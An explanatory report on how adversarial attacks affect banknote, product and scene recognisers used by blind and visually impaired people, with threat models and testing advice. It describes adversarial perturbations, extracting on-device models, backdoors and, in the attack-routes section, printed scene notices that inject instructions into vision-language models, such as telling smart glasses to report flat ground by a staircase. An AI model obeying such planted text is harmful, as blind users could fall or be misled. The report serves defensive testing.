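# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers in assistive tools for blind and visually impaired people

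## The tools, their classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the denominations of a currency. Phone apps, handheld readers and smart glasses use classifiers to name banknotes, groceries and obstacles aloud for people who are blind or have low vision. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays correct when someone has deliberately changed the picture, or the object in front of the camera, to cause an error. Most research on it assumes that a person could look at the picture and correctly identify what it shows. The users of these tools can't do that reliably, or at all, which affects which attacks matter and how to test for them.

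*BankNote-Net* (Oviedo, Vinnakota and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 43 million blind people worldwide and over 200 million with moderate or severe vision impairment, 89% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Far fewer use recognition tools. Envision, which makes an app and glasses for blind people, reached nearly a million users in nine years. Its founders write in *All we had, as far as we could* (2026) that growth becomes very slow at about that number, and that others in the field have reached the same limit.

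### One banknote, from photo to speech

Suppose a user in a shop wants to know whether the note in her hand is a ten or a twenty. She opens the currency mode of an app, holds the note in front of the camera and waits for a voice. Seeing AI, a free app from Microsoft, makes a good example, because Oviedo and colleagues, among them two members of the app's team, published the model on which its currency feature rests. (The app itself runs a variation of the published model.)

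The software crops the frame from the camera to a square and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, the size of the photos the team used to train the model. A 12-megapixel photo has about 240 times as many pixels. Each pixel in the smaller image has three values, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

Oviedo and colleagues then used an encoder, MobileNet V2, to turn each photo into a list of 256 numbers. This neural network is small enough to run on a phone. They trained it to produce similar lists for photos of the same side of the same note and dissimilar lists for photos of different notes, as far as possible regardless of lighting and angle. A last group of layers, the classifier head, turns the list into one score per class. The front and back of a note count as separate classes, so 112 denominations across 17 currencies make 224 classes. If the highest score is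 far enough above the others, the phone speaks the note's value. This model replaced seven separate ones, each for a single currency.

*Bringing Vision to the Blind* (Huynh, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) describes a different design, a Google currency reader with two stages. A lightweight classifier acts as a gate, and only frames that pass it reach a finer recogniser, which uses local features, meaning small distinctive patches of the note. The whole process takes about 150 milliseconds on a Pixel phone. To make such a system report the wrong denomination, an attacker has to get past the gate and also mislead the recogniser. Only testing can show whether that is harder in practice.

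### Where the models run

The simplest tools do one job. A handheld currency reader, such as the one the US government has given free to blind residents, identifies a banknote and speaks its value without needing a network connection.

Phone apps use one camera for many tasks and split the processing between the phone and a server. Google's Lookout, for Android, has seven modes. According to Google's *Use Lookout to explore your surroundings*, the Currency mode reads US dollars, euros and Indian rupees, one note at a time, but not coins. The user has to download a currency before using it, which suggests that the model runs on the phone. Google states that downloaded data lets the Food labels mode work offline. That mode identifies a product either by scanning its barcode and looking up the number or by classifying the appearance of the front of the packet. The Images mode answers follow-up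 questions about a photo in free text and probably relies on a server, though Google does not specify this.

Microsoft's *Seeing AI* project page describes channels for text, currency, people, scenes and products, which the app identifies by barcode. The unofficial *Seeing AI Mobile App Basic Guide* lists short text and currency among the features that work offline, and scene description among those that need a connection. Microsoft has also added generative features. Its *Seeing AI app launches on Android* describes richer photo descriptions on request and a chat function that lets users ask about scanned documents, such as the price of an item on a receipt.

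Be My AI is the automated assistant in Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by phone. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the assistant needs an internet connection, and the company sends each photo to OpenAI, whose model writes the description. That model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in free text. The assistant will therefore try to identify a banknote or a tin of soup, as well as describe a holiday photo, without a separate classifier for each. Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on the assistant for medicine bottles, dosages or other safety matters.

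Smart glasses mostly combine on-device and cloud processing. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, found that products typically run light tasks on the glasses and send heavy reasoning to the cloud, because wearable chips still can't run large multimodal models. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses, for example, have a 12-megapixel camera and a small processor in the frame, but their assistant, Meta AI, runs in the cloud. Envision Glasses do more on the device. Envision lists finding objects, detecting colours and recognising cash as offline features, though users must download the currency before the glasses can recognise it.

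General-purpose glasses are spreading quickly among blind users. Moon (2026) reported in August, in *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses to blind and visually impaired*, that Meta is donating 15,000 pairs to an Irish sight-loss charity. In the United States, the American Council of the Blind's *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* describes a programme that brings the glasses to legally blind veterans. Other developers also build apps for the glasses. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur’s AI app helps others ‘see’ the world*, report that thousands of people in 140 countries use one such app, ScribeMe, which also runs on phones. On a safari in Kenya, it told a blind 16-year-old which animals were around her, how far away they were and what they were doing.

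Where a model runs affects how it can be tested. Anyone who installs an app can access a model file stored on the phone, and the file stays the same until the next update. A model on a server is harder to inspect, and its operator can replace it overnight, so test results may be out of date within weeks. Unless it finds a partner, Envision will stop development on 31 December 2026, after a final update that moves as many features as possible onto the device. Those features will keep working but receive no updates or support, so a weakness found in the cash recogniser in 2027 would not be fixed.

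### Scores, confidence and boundaries

The raw scores from a classifier head have no natural unit. Software converts them with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The outputs are positive and add up to one, so people read them as percentages and call the largest one the model's confidence. For example, if a classifier gave a photo of a euro note scores of 1 for the five, 5 for the ten, 3 for the twenty and 0 for the fifty, softmax would give the ten about 86%, the twenty about 12%, and the other two about 2% combined.

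If something in the picture then raises the score for the twenty from 3 to 8 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the twenty gets 95%. The model's confidence in the wrong answer is now higher than it was in the right one, but the tool announces both answers in the same voice.

Softmax also divides 100% among the model's classes. Unless the developers added a class for "none of these", the percentages for a bus ticket, or for a note from a series released after training, are spread over the known denominations. A confidence of 0.99 does not guarantee that 99 in 100 such answers are right, so developers have to measure how often they are. Oviedo and colleagues tuned the deployed Seeing AI model for precision on predictions with a confidence of 0.99 or above to limit false announcements. Such a threshold helps when a poor photo spreads the confidence over several denominations, but it helps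 much less against a change that drives up one wrong score. Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) describes the app's answers as "probabilistic outputs" and tells blind users not to make the app their primary or only means of learning about their environment.

A VLM's vision encoder turns the photo into numbers, and its language model uses them to write a sentence one token at a time, with a softmax over its entire vocabulary at each step. The model has no list of denominations and no single confidence score to threshold. The user hears the sentence but not the probabilities.

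Every possible photo can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each number the network receives. The classifier divides this space into regions, and a decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the two highest scores are equal. A clear photo of a ten lies inside the region for tens. The photo can change a lot in most directions before the classifier's answer changes, but in a few directions a very small change moves it across a boundary.

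### Building on a public network

Few developers of assistive tools have enough photos to train a network from scratch. Transfer learning lets them take a network that someone else has trained on a large public collection, keep most of what it has learned and train the rest of the network for their own task. Oviedo and colleagues started from a MobileNet V2 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photos of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. They froze the bottom layers, up to the 96th, and trained the rest on banknotes. The bottom layers of such networks respond to edges and textures, which banknotes have in common with nearly all other objects, so the team could train the network with an average of 110 photos per class.

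This makes a tool less secure, because anyone can download the same ImageNet network and study the layers that the tool reuses. For Seeing AI, Microsoft has also released the trained banknote encoder, which helps developers who want to add a currency but also gives attackers a model similar to the deployed one to test attacks on. A model used in this way is called a surrogate model. An attack "transfers" when a perturbation made for one model also works against a different one, which is a separate idea from transfer learning. Shared layers probably make this kind of transfer easier, but how much easier has to be measured.

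### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or object that someone chose to make a model give a wrong output. Blur, camera noise, glare or a thumb over the corner of a banknote can also cause a wrong output, but nobody chose them for that purpose. Google warns Lookout users that poor lighting, blur, low resolution and occlusion can affect the results of its Images mode. The volunteers who photographed banknotes for Oviedo and colleagues deliberately worked in such conditions so that the model could be trained to handle them.

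Training of this kind gives limited protection against an attacker, partly because random changes largely cancel out, while an attacker's changes add up. When random noise slightly alters each of the 150,528 numbers, some changes raise the score for the twenty and about as many lower it. An attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all raise the score, and together even tiny changes can move the photo across the boundary. A classifier may therefore read grainy photos almost perfectly and still fail on a photo with far smaller changes. For the same reason, the error rate on ordinary photos, however carefully collected, is a poor guide to the error rate under attack.

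Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed this for deep networks in 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture, and found changes too faint for people to notice. Other networks also mislabelled many of the altered pictures, including some networks trained on different pictures. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that such inputs sat in rare pockets of the space of images. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave a simpler explanation, which didn't require such pockets, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that a network is vulnerable if its scores change roughly linearly with small changes to its inputs and it has very many inputs, because the effects of the small changes add up. Their photo of a panda, which a network labelled a gibbon with over 99% confidence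 after a faint change, became the standard illustration of the subject.

In those early experiments, the researchers edited image files. Users of assistive tools can encounter edited files too, because Be My AI accepts pictures shared from a website or from Facebook, and whoever posted the picture controls every pixel. When a user points the camera at a banknote instead, the attacker has to change the note itself with ink, print or a sticker, and the change must still fool the classifier despite the angle, the light and the reduction to 224 by 224 pixels.

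### Imperceptible to whom

Researchers commonly keep perturbations small enough that a person comparing the original and altered images would see no difference. This limit reflects the assumption that an attack fails if the victim notices it. The assumption is reasonable for a sighted shopper, but a blind shopper may miss a patterned sticker on a packet, or ink across the corner of a banknote, even when it is visible to everyone else in the shop.

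Touch or another person might then reveal the attack. A finger can feel the edge of a thick sticker, but ink and print are flat. A cashier or friend may well see the mark but has little reason to suspect an attack, because banknotes pick up scribbles and packets carry promotional stickers. Some people with low vision will see a large bright patch but miss a faint pattern, and others will see neither, so no single size of change is imperceptible to all the users of one app.

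Tests should still include faint perturbations, particularly for pictures that arrive as files. But a test limited to faint perturbations leaves out visible marks that would work on these users, and an attacker generally needs less skill to make a large mark than to make one that is hidden.

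## Who could attack such a tool, and what a wrong answer costs

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Developers should write one before testing, because it determines which tests are worth running. A threat model for a banknote reader might describe a taxi driver who wants a blind passenger to accept a five-dollar note as a twenty in her change. He has the same app on his own phone, so he can mark a note, try it, and mark it again until the app identifies it as a twenty. He can't touch her phone or control how she holds the note, and nobody else is in the car to check it for her.

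The test depends on each of these details. The driver's attack here is black-box, meaning he has no access to the model's structure or parameters. If he could extract the model from the app and study it, the attack would be white-box and he would need far fewer tries. If a friend were in the back seat, the mark would also have to look harmless.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, wrote a threat model for smart glasses that run a vision-language model. Their attacker can put text where the camera will see it, but can't tamper with the glasses, inspect the model or hear the user's question. The attacker knows only the kind of place, such as a stairway, and so roughly what people ask there. The best attack uses the wording and position that succeed most often across those questions. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (2026) also counts voice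 recordings, behaviour patterns and the connection to the server among the things to protect, so an attacker may be able to harm a blind user without involving the camera.

### Routes to the model

An attacker has the most control over a picture that reaches the tool as a file, and a sighted friend who opens the same file may see nothing wrong. Attacks are easier when the model is stored on the phone. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) found that attackers can easily extract the models in most Android apps, and their attack succeeded on all ten real apps they tested. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) made a cash-recognition app misread 28 of 50 altered images. The motive for such an attack is less clear, because people pay with physical banknotes rather than photos of them. A harasser might send a picture that an assistant will describe falsely or offensively.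 A dishonest seller could alter a product photo so that the assistant misdescribes it, but posting a photo of a better product would be simpler.

Huang and Chen got their 28 misreadings by altering image files, so the result does not show that 28 real banknotes would be misread. A mark on a real banknote must still fool the classifier when the user photographs it. This may be easier against an app that examines a stream of frames, if one misread frame is enough to trigger an announcement.

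Criminals already alter real notes to fool people. The U.S. Secret Service's *Raised Notes* describes a common method, gluing numerals from a higher denomination to the corners of a lower one. The portrait and the rest of the design still belong to the lower note, so a classifier might give either answer, and a developer can easily test which. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Fake $100 Bills Making The Rounds In Wyoming* (2026), counterfeiters were bleaching $1 notes and passing them as hundreds, which got past the pens that shops use to test the paper. A classifier that labels such a note a hundred is working as designed, since its classes are denominations and not "real" and "fake". The same is true if it assigns a denomination to prop money. The U.S. Currency Education Program tells shops to look for the words "For Motion Picture Use Only", but a tool that announces only the denomination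 won't read them to a blind cashier.

A VLM may treat text in the scene as an instruction, so an attacker can put words on packets or walls to mislead it. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a notice beside a staircase that instructs the model to report flat ground. The attacker needs a printer and a few minutes alone, but no knowledge of the model. Passers-by could read the notice and take it down, so Li and colleagues also tried Chinese and German text, which people nearby might not understand, and fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Such notices would appeal mainly to pranksters and harassers, because there is little money to be made from them. A trader who wants to pass off cheap or expired food has a reason to change its label, and if the user's app relies on barcodes, a sticker with another product's barcode is enough.

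Someone who controls a screen can change the picture and remove it afterwards. The most likely case is a customer who shows the user a fake payment confirmation on a phone. Even a tool that reads the screen perfectly will repeat the false information. An attacker can also project a pattern onto an object without leaving a mark, but has to be present with a projector, in light dim enough for the pattern to show.

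The last route is to tamper with the app or the model itself. Huang and Chen cite earlier work on adding backdoors to models on phones. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that produces a chosen error whenever a certain pattern appears. To use one, an attacker must get a modified app onto the user's phone or break into the developer's systems, and anyone who can do that can probably steal something worth more than the change from a $20 bill. A dishonest employee or supplier is more worrying, because one altered model would reach every user. Ordinary software security, such as signed updates, protects against this, while testing the classifier on altered pictures helps little.

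### How people cheat blind customers and cashiers

The best figures on cash are old and come from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Study to Address Options for Enabling the Blind and Visually Impaired Community* (2009), for which a research team surveyed 402 blind and visually impaired people in the United States. In the previous year, 36% believed they had received incorrect change, and 62% had handed over a wrong denomination. Seventy percent felt vulnerable using cash. The survey did not separate theft from honest mistakes or include sighted people for comparison. The team also recruited at the conventions of two advocacy organisations, whose members may not be typical.

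Participants in the team's focus groups thought short-changing was more likely when nobody else was present, and the most common setting in their stories was a taxi to an airport or hotel. Some recalled a bystander who told them they were getting the wrong change, but bystanders are not dependable. In ABC News' *Customers Speak Up When Clerk Shortchanges Blind Person* (2009), an actor playing a bakery clerk gave blind actors one-dollar bills and said they were a twenty and a ten. No customer intervened during half of the blind man's shopping trips. This was a television stunt with few trials. The clerk was also loudly insulting, and a quiet cheat would probably attract even less attention.

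Customers also cheat blind vendors by lying about the value of a note. Kent Parker, the blind operator of a deli in an Ohio courthouse, estimated in Fox News' *Woman Charged With Scamming Blind Deli Clerk, Could Face Felony* that customers tried this about three times a year, typically by handing him a $1 note and calling it a ten or a twenty. Parker relied on his staff to check notes and on sheriff's deputies who watched his security cameras. Cincinnati Magazine's *Blind Justice* reports dozens of arrests at the deli over 16 years, for shoplifting as well as scams. The state agency that supports more than 120 businesses of this kind knew of no similar crimes at the others, but their operators don't have to report any. Parker's experience is a poor basis for estimating a national rate because a courthouse has unusually many petty criminals and police.

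The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a 17-year-old gave a blind cashier at a college cafeteria a $5 note and asked for change for a twenty. She discovered the trick when she ran the note through an electronic scanner.

Blind vendors on Chennai's trains complained of being cheated after India changed its notes and coins, according to DT Next's *Govts poor vision leaves visually impaired vendors struggling with new notes*. The United Blind Persons of Fiji complained that the country's new notes no longer differ clearly in size, so members can't tell them apart by touch, a check that needs no camera (FBC News, 2026).

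None of these reports describes a criminal fooling the classifier in a blind person's tool, and researchers carried out the attacks in the technical studies themselves. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such crime has happened, because the victim would hear a normal announcement in the app's usual voice and, on discovering the loss later, would probably blame the app or the cashier.

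### The cost of a wrong answer

When the tool misreads a banknote, the harm depends on which way it errs and on who is handing over the note. Suppose it identifies a $5 note as a $20. If a cashier gives the user that note in place of a $20 she is owed, she accepts it and loses $15. If she is paying with it, an honest cashier will ask for more, and she suffers only embarrassment. If the tool instead identifies a $20 note as a $5, she may spend it as a $5 and lose $15 unless the cashier speaks up. If she is correctly given the $20 as change, she may accuse an honest cashier of cheating her.

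A cheat who pays a blind person in notes gains when the tool reads them as worth more than they are. Errors in the other direction are harder to exploit, because the attacker would have to mark a note already in the victim's purse, or mark one and hope to be there when she spends it. Tests should count the two kinds of error separately. They should also account for blind sellers, who can lose goods as well as change. If a customer pays for a $2 coffee with a $1 note that the tool reads as a twenty, the seller hands over the coffee and $18 in change.

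A user who misreads a banknote can lose no more than the difference between two denominations, plus the value of any goods involved. The harm from misidentifying a medicine or allergen has no such limit. A user who takes the wrong tablets, or eats nuts because the tool misidentified a packet of biscuits, may learn of the error only when she falls ill. Be My Eyes warns users not to rely on its assistant for medicine, but someone alone with two similar boxes may do so anyway. Ordinary misreadings are a greater danger here than deliberate attacks, which seem unlikely because someone with access to the medicine cabinet and a wish to do harm could swap the tablets between boxes, which no classifier could detect from the outside of the box.

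Missing an obstacle is much more dangerous than reporting one that isn't there. A false warning about a stair wastes a few seconds, but a missed stair can cause a serious fall. A cane or guide dog will often find the stair first, so the risk is greatest for users who have started to trust the glasses instead. A wrong exit direction is a nuisance on most days but could be fatal in a fire.

Some attacks target the wording of the answer. Li and colleagues include notices that make a model insult the person in view, describe an event only negatively or refuse to describe the scene. The first two can embarrass or mislead the user. A refusal is usually safer than a false statement, but it still leaves the user without help, possibly at a bad moment.

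### Is the threat realistic?

The case against worrying about these attacks is mostly that criminals have easier or more profitable options. A cheat who wants $15 from a blind shopper can hand her a five and call it a twenty, which requires no printer or copy of the app and leaves no doctored note as evidence. Criminals who want more can steal bank logins online, which are worth far more than a misread banknote. *Broken Access* (2026) describes how websites can identify blind visitors by detecting their accessibility extensions, and how screen readers can hide the small differences between a real web address and a fake one.

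The counterfeiting rate gives a rough idea of how rare attacks on a banknote-reading app would be. The Federal Reserve estimated that at most about 1 in 40,000 US notes is counterfeit. If an app misidentified 1 note in 1,000 through ordinary error, a user who checked 40,000 notes would get about 40 wrong answers and encounter at most about one counterfeit. Notes altered to fool an app must be much rarer than counterfeits, although a cheat who targeted blind customers would make such notes more common for them.

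This is a convincing forecast for the next year or two, but it depends on the simple lie continuing to work. The lie fails when the victim checks the note, as the cafeteria cashier did. In the 2009 survey, 83% of respondents said they never used a currency reader when they went out, but free phone apps have since made checking much easier. If more blind people check their cash, cheats will gain less from lying and have more reason to use a note that passes the check.

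Attacks can also spread in a way that lies can't, because a mark that fools one copy of an offline app will probably fool every copy until the next update. One skilled person could design the mark and many others could print it. Notices aimed at VLMs don't require that skill. A blind user alone in a taxi may have no evidence of a banknote's value except the app's spoken answer, while a sighted passenger could catch the app's mistake by looking at the note.

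Developers should therefore put most of their effort into ordinary errors, but also test their tools against marks and words that an attacker could produce cheaply. Some of these tests will be useful even without an attacker, since scribbled-on notes and oddly worded signs already exist. The plausibility ratings in the table are judgements based on motive, cost and known cases, not measured rates.

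| Task | Route | Plausibility | Harm from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking cash received | A low note that the giver calls a higher one, with no attack on the model | Documented; a working reader exposes it | The difference in value, plus goods if the victim is a seller |
| Checking cash received | Glued numerals, ink or a printed pattern on a real note | Low now; could rise as more people use readers | The same, and the reader supports the lie |
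| Naming a banknote in a stored image | Faint changes to the file | Very low outside research | Little, as no cash changes hands |
| Identifying food or medicine | False label or barcode sticker | Low; some motive for dishonest traders | Illness, possibly death |
| Finding stairs or exits | Printed notice near the hazard | Low; easy to do but with little to gain | A fall, or the wrong way out in a fire |
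| Describing people, events or shared pictures | Text in the scene or an altered file | Low to moderate; harassment is cheap | Distress, embarrassment or a false belief |
| Reading a screen or a lit object | Controlled display or projected light | Low; a fake payment screen is likelier than a projector | Usually the value of the sale |
| Any task | Tampered app or model | Very low, but one success could reach every user | Any of the above, for many people at once |

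## Measuring ordinary errors first

To know what an attack does to a banknote reader, a developer first needs to know how often the reader fails without one. The attack success rate alone can make two readers look equally good when they aren't, because it counts only the photos each reader got right before the attack. Suppose one reader correctly names the note in 950 of 1,000 ordinary photos and another in 750, and an attack then makes each fail on 40% of the photos it had got right. Both have an attack success rate of 40%, but the first still names 570 notes correctly under attack, a robust accuracy of 57%, while the second names only 450, or 45%.

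The ordinary photos have to resemble those in the attack test. If a tester compares flat, well-lit scans with photos that blind people took of marked notes, she will blame the marks for errors that blur caused. To avoid this, she can ask the same people to photograph the same notes with and without the mark. She should also count wrong answers separately from refusals, because a user can take another photo after a refusal but will probably act on a wrong answer. The spoken-error rate, the share of attempts in which the tool announces a wrong answer, therefore matters more to users than accuracy.

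### Photos that blind people take

Someone who can't see the screen can't easily check that the object they are photographing is in the frame. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), which introduced the first public collection of images and questions from blind people, lists blur, poor light and a finger over the lens among the reasons a photo may not show what the user is asking about.

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduces VizWiz-Classification, a test for image classifiers. It contains 8,900 photos, selected from 39,189 that blind people had sent to remote helpers, and each shows at least one of 200 kinds of object from ImageNet. Crowdworkers had already checked 7,147 of these photos for flaws and found at least one in about 73%. Poor framing was the most common flaw (3,755 photos), followed by blur (2,528) and rotation (1,112). In 169 photos,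 something covered part of the view.

They then ran 100 classifiers on the photos. The best one correctly classified 87.0% of ImageNet's test pictures but only 57.2% of the blind photographers' pictures. The same model scored 59.7% on the photos without flaws and 51.8% on those with them, so flaws explain only a small part of the drop. The rest probably comes from what the photos show, such as cluttered rooms and objects at unusual angles. Across all 100 models, the typical loss was 17.5 points when something covered the object, 14.6 for rotation, 7.5 for poor framing and 6 for blur. The figure for covered objects is uncertain because it is based on few photos.

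Sixty of the models had been trained with methods meant to make them more robust, including adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to fool the model. As a group, these models did no better on blind people's photos than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Models trained on larger datasets beat the prediction by about 4 points. Bafghi and Gurari compared their results with ImageNet-C, a popular test that adds artificial blur, noise and similar damage to good pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet-C corresponded to only about half a point on the real flawed photos. Developers will therefore learn more from collecting real blurred photos than from blurring good ones with software.

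A banknote reader should score much higher than 57%, since it chooses among a few denominations rather than hundreds of kinds of object. But the test is easier than real use, because Bafghi and Gurari kept a photo only if at least two of five people had named the object when describing it. This removed most photos that were too poor for anyone to recognise the object.

Many newer tools rely on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Developers reuse its vision encoder in larger systems. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower for photos and videos from blind and low-vision users than for pictures from the web. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

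Since one photo often has several flaws, Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each flaw with the others held constant. In ORBIT, a collection of videos that 67 blind and low-vision people made of their own belongings, bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points and blur by 11. In VizWiz-Classification, the same flaws lowered it by 8 points and 1 point. Because these results differ so much, a developer can't use either set of numbers for banknotes and has to label the flaws in her own photos and repeat the analysis.

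CLIP was also less accurate on objects that rarely appear online. When it had to choose among 20 objects filmed on a plain background, it recognised 58.9% of everyday objects but only 41.8% of assistive objects for blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices. Captions in three large training collections mentioned the assistive objects about 16 times less often than everyday ones. Giving the model five example images of each object raised the scores to 88.3% and 86.2%, though a gap of nearly 15 points remained in cluttered scenes. Banknotes from small countries may well pose the same problem, which a test on dollars and euros would miss.

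### Naming products from flawed photos

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how photo flaws affect vision-language models. They asked four models to describe each of 1,859 product photos from the VizWiz collections, 729 without flaws and 1,130 with them. Researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, without serious errors.

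| Flaws in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Blur, poor framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
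| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only on good photos would measure an error rate of 1.5%, but the rate on flawed photos is about 25%. Photo quality doesn't entirely explain the errors, because the researchers had dropped every picture in which they could not identify the product themselves. Some rows in the table are based on few photos. For example, GPT-4.1 scored higher on photos with three flaws than on photos with only blur and rotation, which is probably due to chance.

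The 25% includes captions that left out the brand or flavour as well as captions that got it wrong, so it overstates how often a user would hear wrong information. A user who hears "a can of beans" at least knows that something is missing. Garg and colleagues also excluded photos of currency, so the table provides no direct evidence about banknotes. All four models are more than a year old. Current ones probably do better, but a developer would have to repeat this kind of test to find out.

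Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use such tools. Most needed two or three photos to identify a product, and two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. More than half rarely or never checked a caption with a sighted person. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, described a tool that confused canned pears with canned peaches. Few users will catch an error like that unless they have a reason to doubt the answer.

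### What a banknote reader's accuracy figure means

Recent papers on currency recognition mostly report accuracies between about 92% and 99.9%, but some of the highest figures are for detecting counterfeits rather than naming the denomination. *Quantitative Currency Evaluation in Low-Resource Settings through Pattern Analysis* (Ovi, Hossain and Biswas, 2025) cites a counterfeit-detection accuracy of 99.9%, and *Recognizing Egyptian currency for people with visual impairment using deep learning models* (Ghanem, Youness and colleagues, 2025) cites one of 99.87%. The recent denomination results that the two papers cite range from about 91% to 99%.

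Even if the true accuracy were 98%, someone who checks five notes a day would get a wrong or missing answer about every ten days. More seriously, the figure may not hold for her at all, because it depends on whose photos the researchers used and how they split them between training and testing.

BankNote-Net, the dataset behind Seeing AI's currency feature, has 24,826 photos of 112 denominations from 17 currencies. For each currency, Oviedo and colleagues recruited one or two volunteers or paid online workers in the country where it circulates. Using so few people made it easier to cover every denomination, but the researchers acknowledge that the collectors' habits and phone cameras may limit the variety of the photos.

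Their main test was demanding in that they trained the encoder on 16 currencies and left out the seventeenth, to see whether what it had learned would carry over to unfamiliar notes. They then had to train a classifier head on the seventeenth currency, so they split its photos at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The test shows that the encoder is useful for a new currency, but it doesn't show how well the classifier works for a new person with a different phone, because the same one or two people took both the training and test photos.

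Ghanem and colleagues used 2,000 photos of Egyptian notes from a public competition. They split the photos at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Their best model reached a precision of 96.8%, meaning that about 97 of every 100 notes it identified were correct. Repeating the test this way shows that the result doesn't depend on one favorable split, but the training and test photos still come from the same sources. For a second model, they report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall (the share of notes that the model finds), of 0.99. The stated precision of 0.856 and recall of 0.99 give an F1 of only 0.92, so the numbers may come from different confidence settings.

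Wear on a banknote is harder to measure than blur. Ovi and colleagues propose a damage index that compares a note with a clean reference, combining missing paper, changed colours, damaged edges and lost printed features. It runs from 1 for a pristine note to 0 for an unusable one. One of their four sample notes scored 0.84 even though the software found none of its 23 printed features, so the index seems to be a better measure of whether a note can be spent than of whether a classifier can read it. Sorting test notes by hand into crisp, worn and torn, and reporting the errors for each group, would be cruder but more useful to a developer.

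### Splitting photos by note, phone, place and user

Suppose someone photographs the same banknote 100 times on her kitchen table. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 of the photos in the training set and 20 in the test set. The classifier can then get the 20 right by recognising a crease, the tablecloth or the phone's slight yellow tint, none of which will help with another user's photos. Taking fewer photos of each note hardly reduces the problem. With five photos per note and the same split, the chance that none of the other four photos of a test photo's note are in the training set is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%.

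Test accuracy can be inflated when edited copies of the same photo appear in both the training and test sets. Shreya, Siddique and Tasnim (2025), in *Real-Time Currency Detection and Voice Feedback for Visually Impaired Individuals*, report 97.73% accuracy on dollars, euros and Bangladeshi taka. They rotated their photos by 30 and 60 degrees, then turned every version by quarter turns, producing 25,012 images in total. They say they divided the images into training, validation and test sets only after this. If so, the model may have been trained on one copy of a photo and tested on another. Their published counts suggest that the overlap was smaller than this order of steps implies, because the count for every class in every set is a multiple of four, as it would be if the quarter-turn copies had stayed together. The 30- and 60-degree copies could still have been split between the training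 and test sets.

Ovi and colleagues found identical or nearly identical images within three public collections of Bangladeshi banknote photos. Other researchers may have used these collections without noticing the duplicates. Ovi and colleagues removed them with a perceptual hash, a short code that is almost the same for similar-looking images. Their models then reached F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.95 on the combined collection. These scores are lower than many in the field, but removing duplicates may not be the reason, because the models and photos also differ. A perceptual hash also can't detect when two different photos show the same note on the same table.

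A better split keeps related photos together:

1. For every photo, record the note's serial number, the phone, the place and the photographer.
2. Assign whole photographers to the training, tuning or test set before making any rotated or blurred copies.
3. Remove from the test set any photo whose note, phone model or place also appears in the training set.
4. Choose settings such as Seeing AI's 0.99 confidence threshold on the tuning set, and leave the test set alone until the end.

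The third step can discard a lot of photos, because many people own the same phone. A developer with little data could instead run several tests that each change one thing. If accuracy fell from 98% to 96% on new notes but to 85% with new photographers, she would know to recruit more people rather than collect more notes. She should also report the error rate for each photographer, because the tool may hardly work for one person even when the average is high. Because error rates can differ so much between people, 2,000 photos from five people are much weaker evidence than 2,000 from 200 people, and any sample size calculation has to allow for this.

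BankNote-Net can't support such a split. If only one person collected a currency's photos, nobody is left for testing, and with two collectors the test would cover only one person. Oviedo and colleagues released only the encoder's 256-number summaries of the photos, because some countries restrict reproducing banknotes. Other researchers can train classifiers on these summaries but can't add blur or an adversarial perturbation to the original photos.

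None of these currency papers compares a random split with a split by note or user on the same photos. The random splits probably overstate accuracy for new users, but the papers don't show by how much.

### Testing with people who have sight loss

A careful split still leaves out much of what happens when someone uses the tool, such as how she holds the note and responds to an unclear answer. Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai (2024), in *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research*, found that researchers seldom test this. They identified 648 papers from 2017 to 2022 on AI tools for people with visual impairments and read a random sample of 100. Eighty-five of these presented a working demonstration or example output, but only 16 reported a test with at least one visually impaired person.

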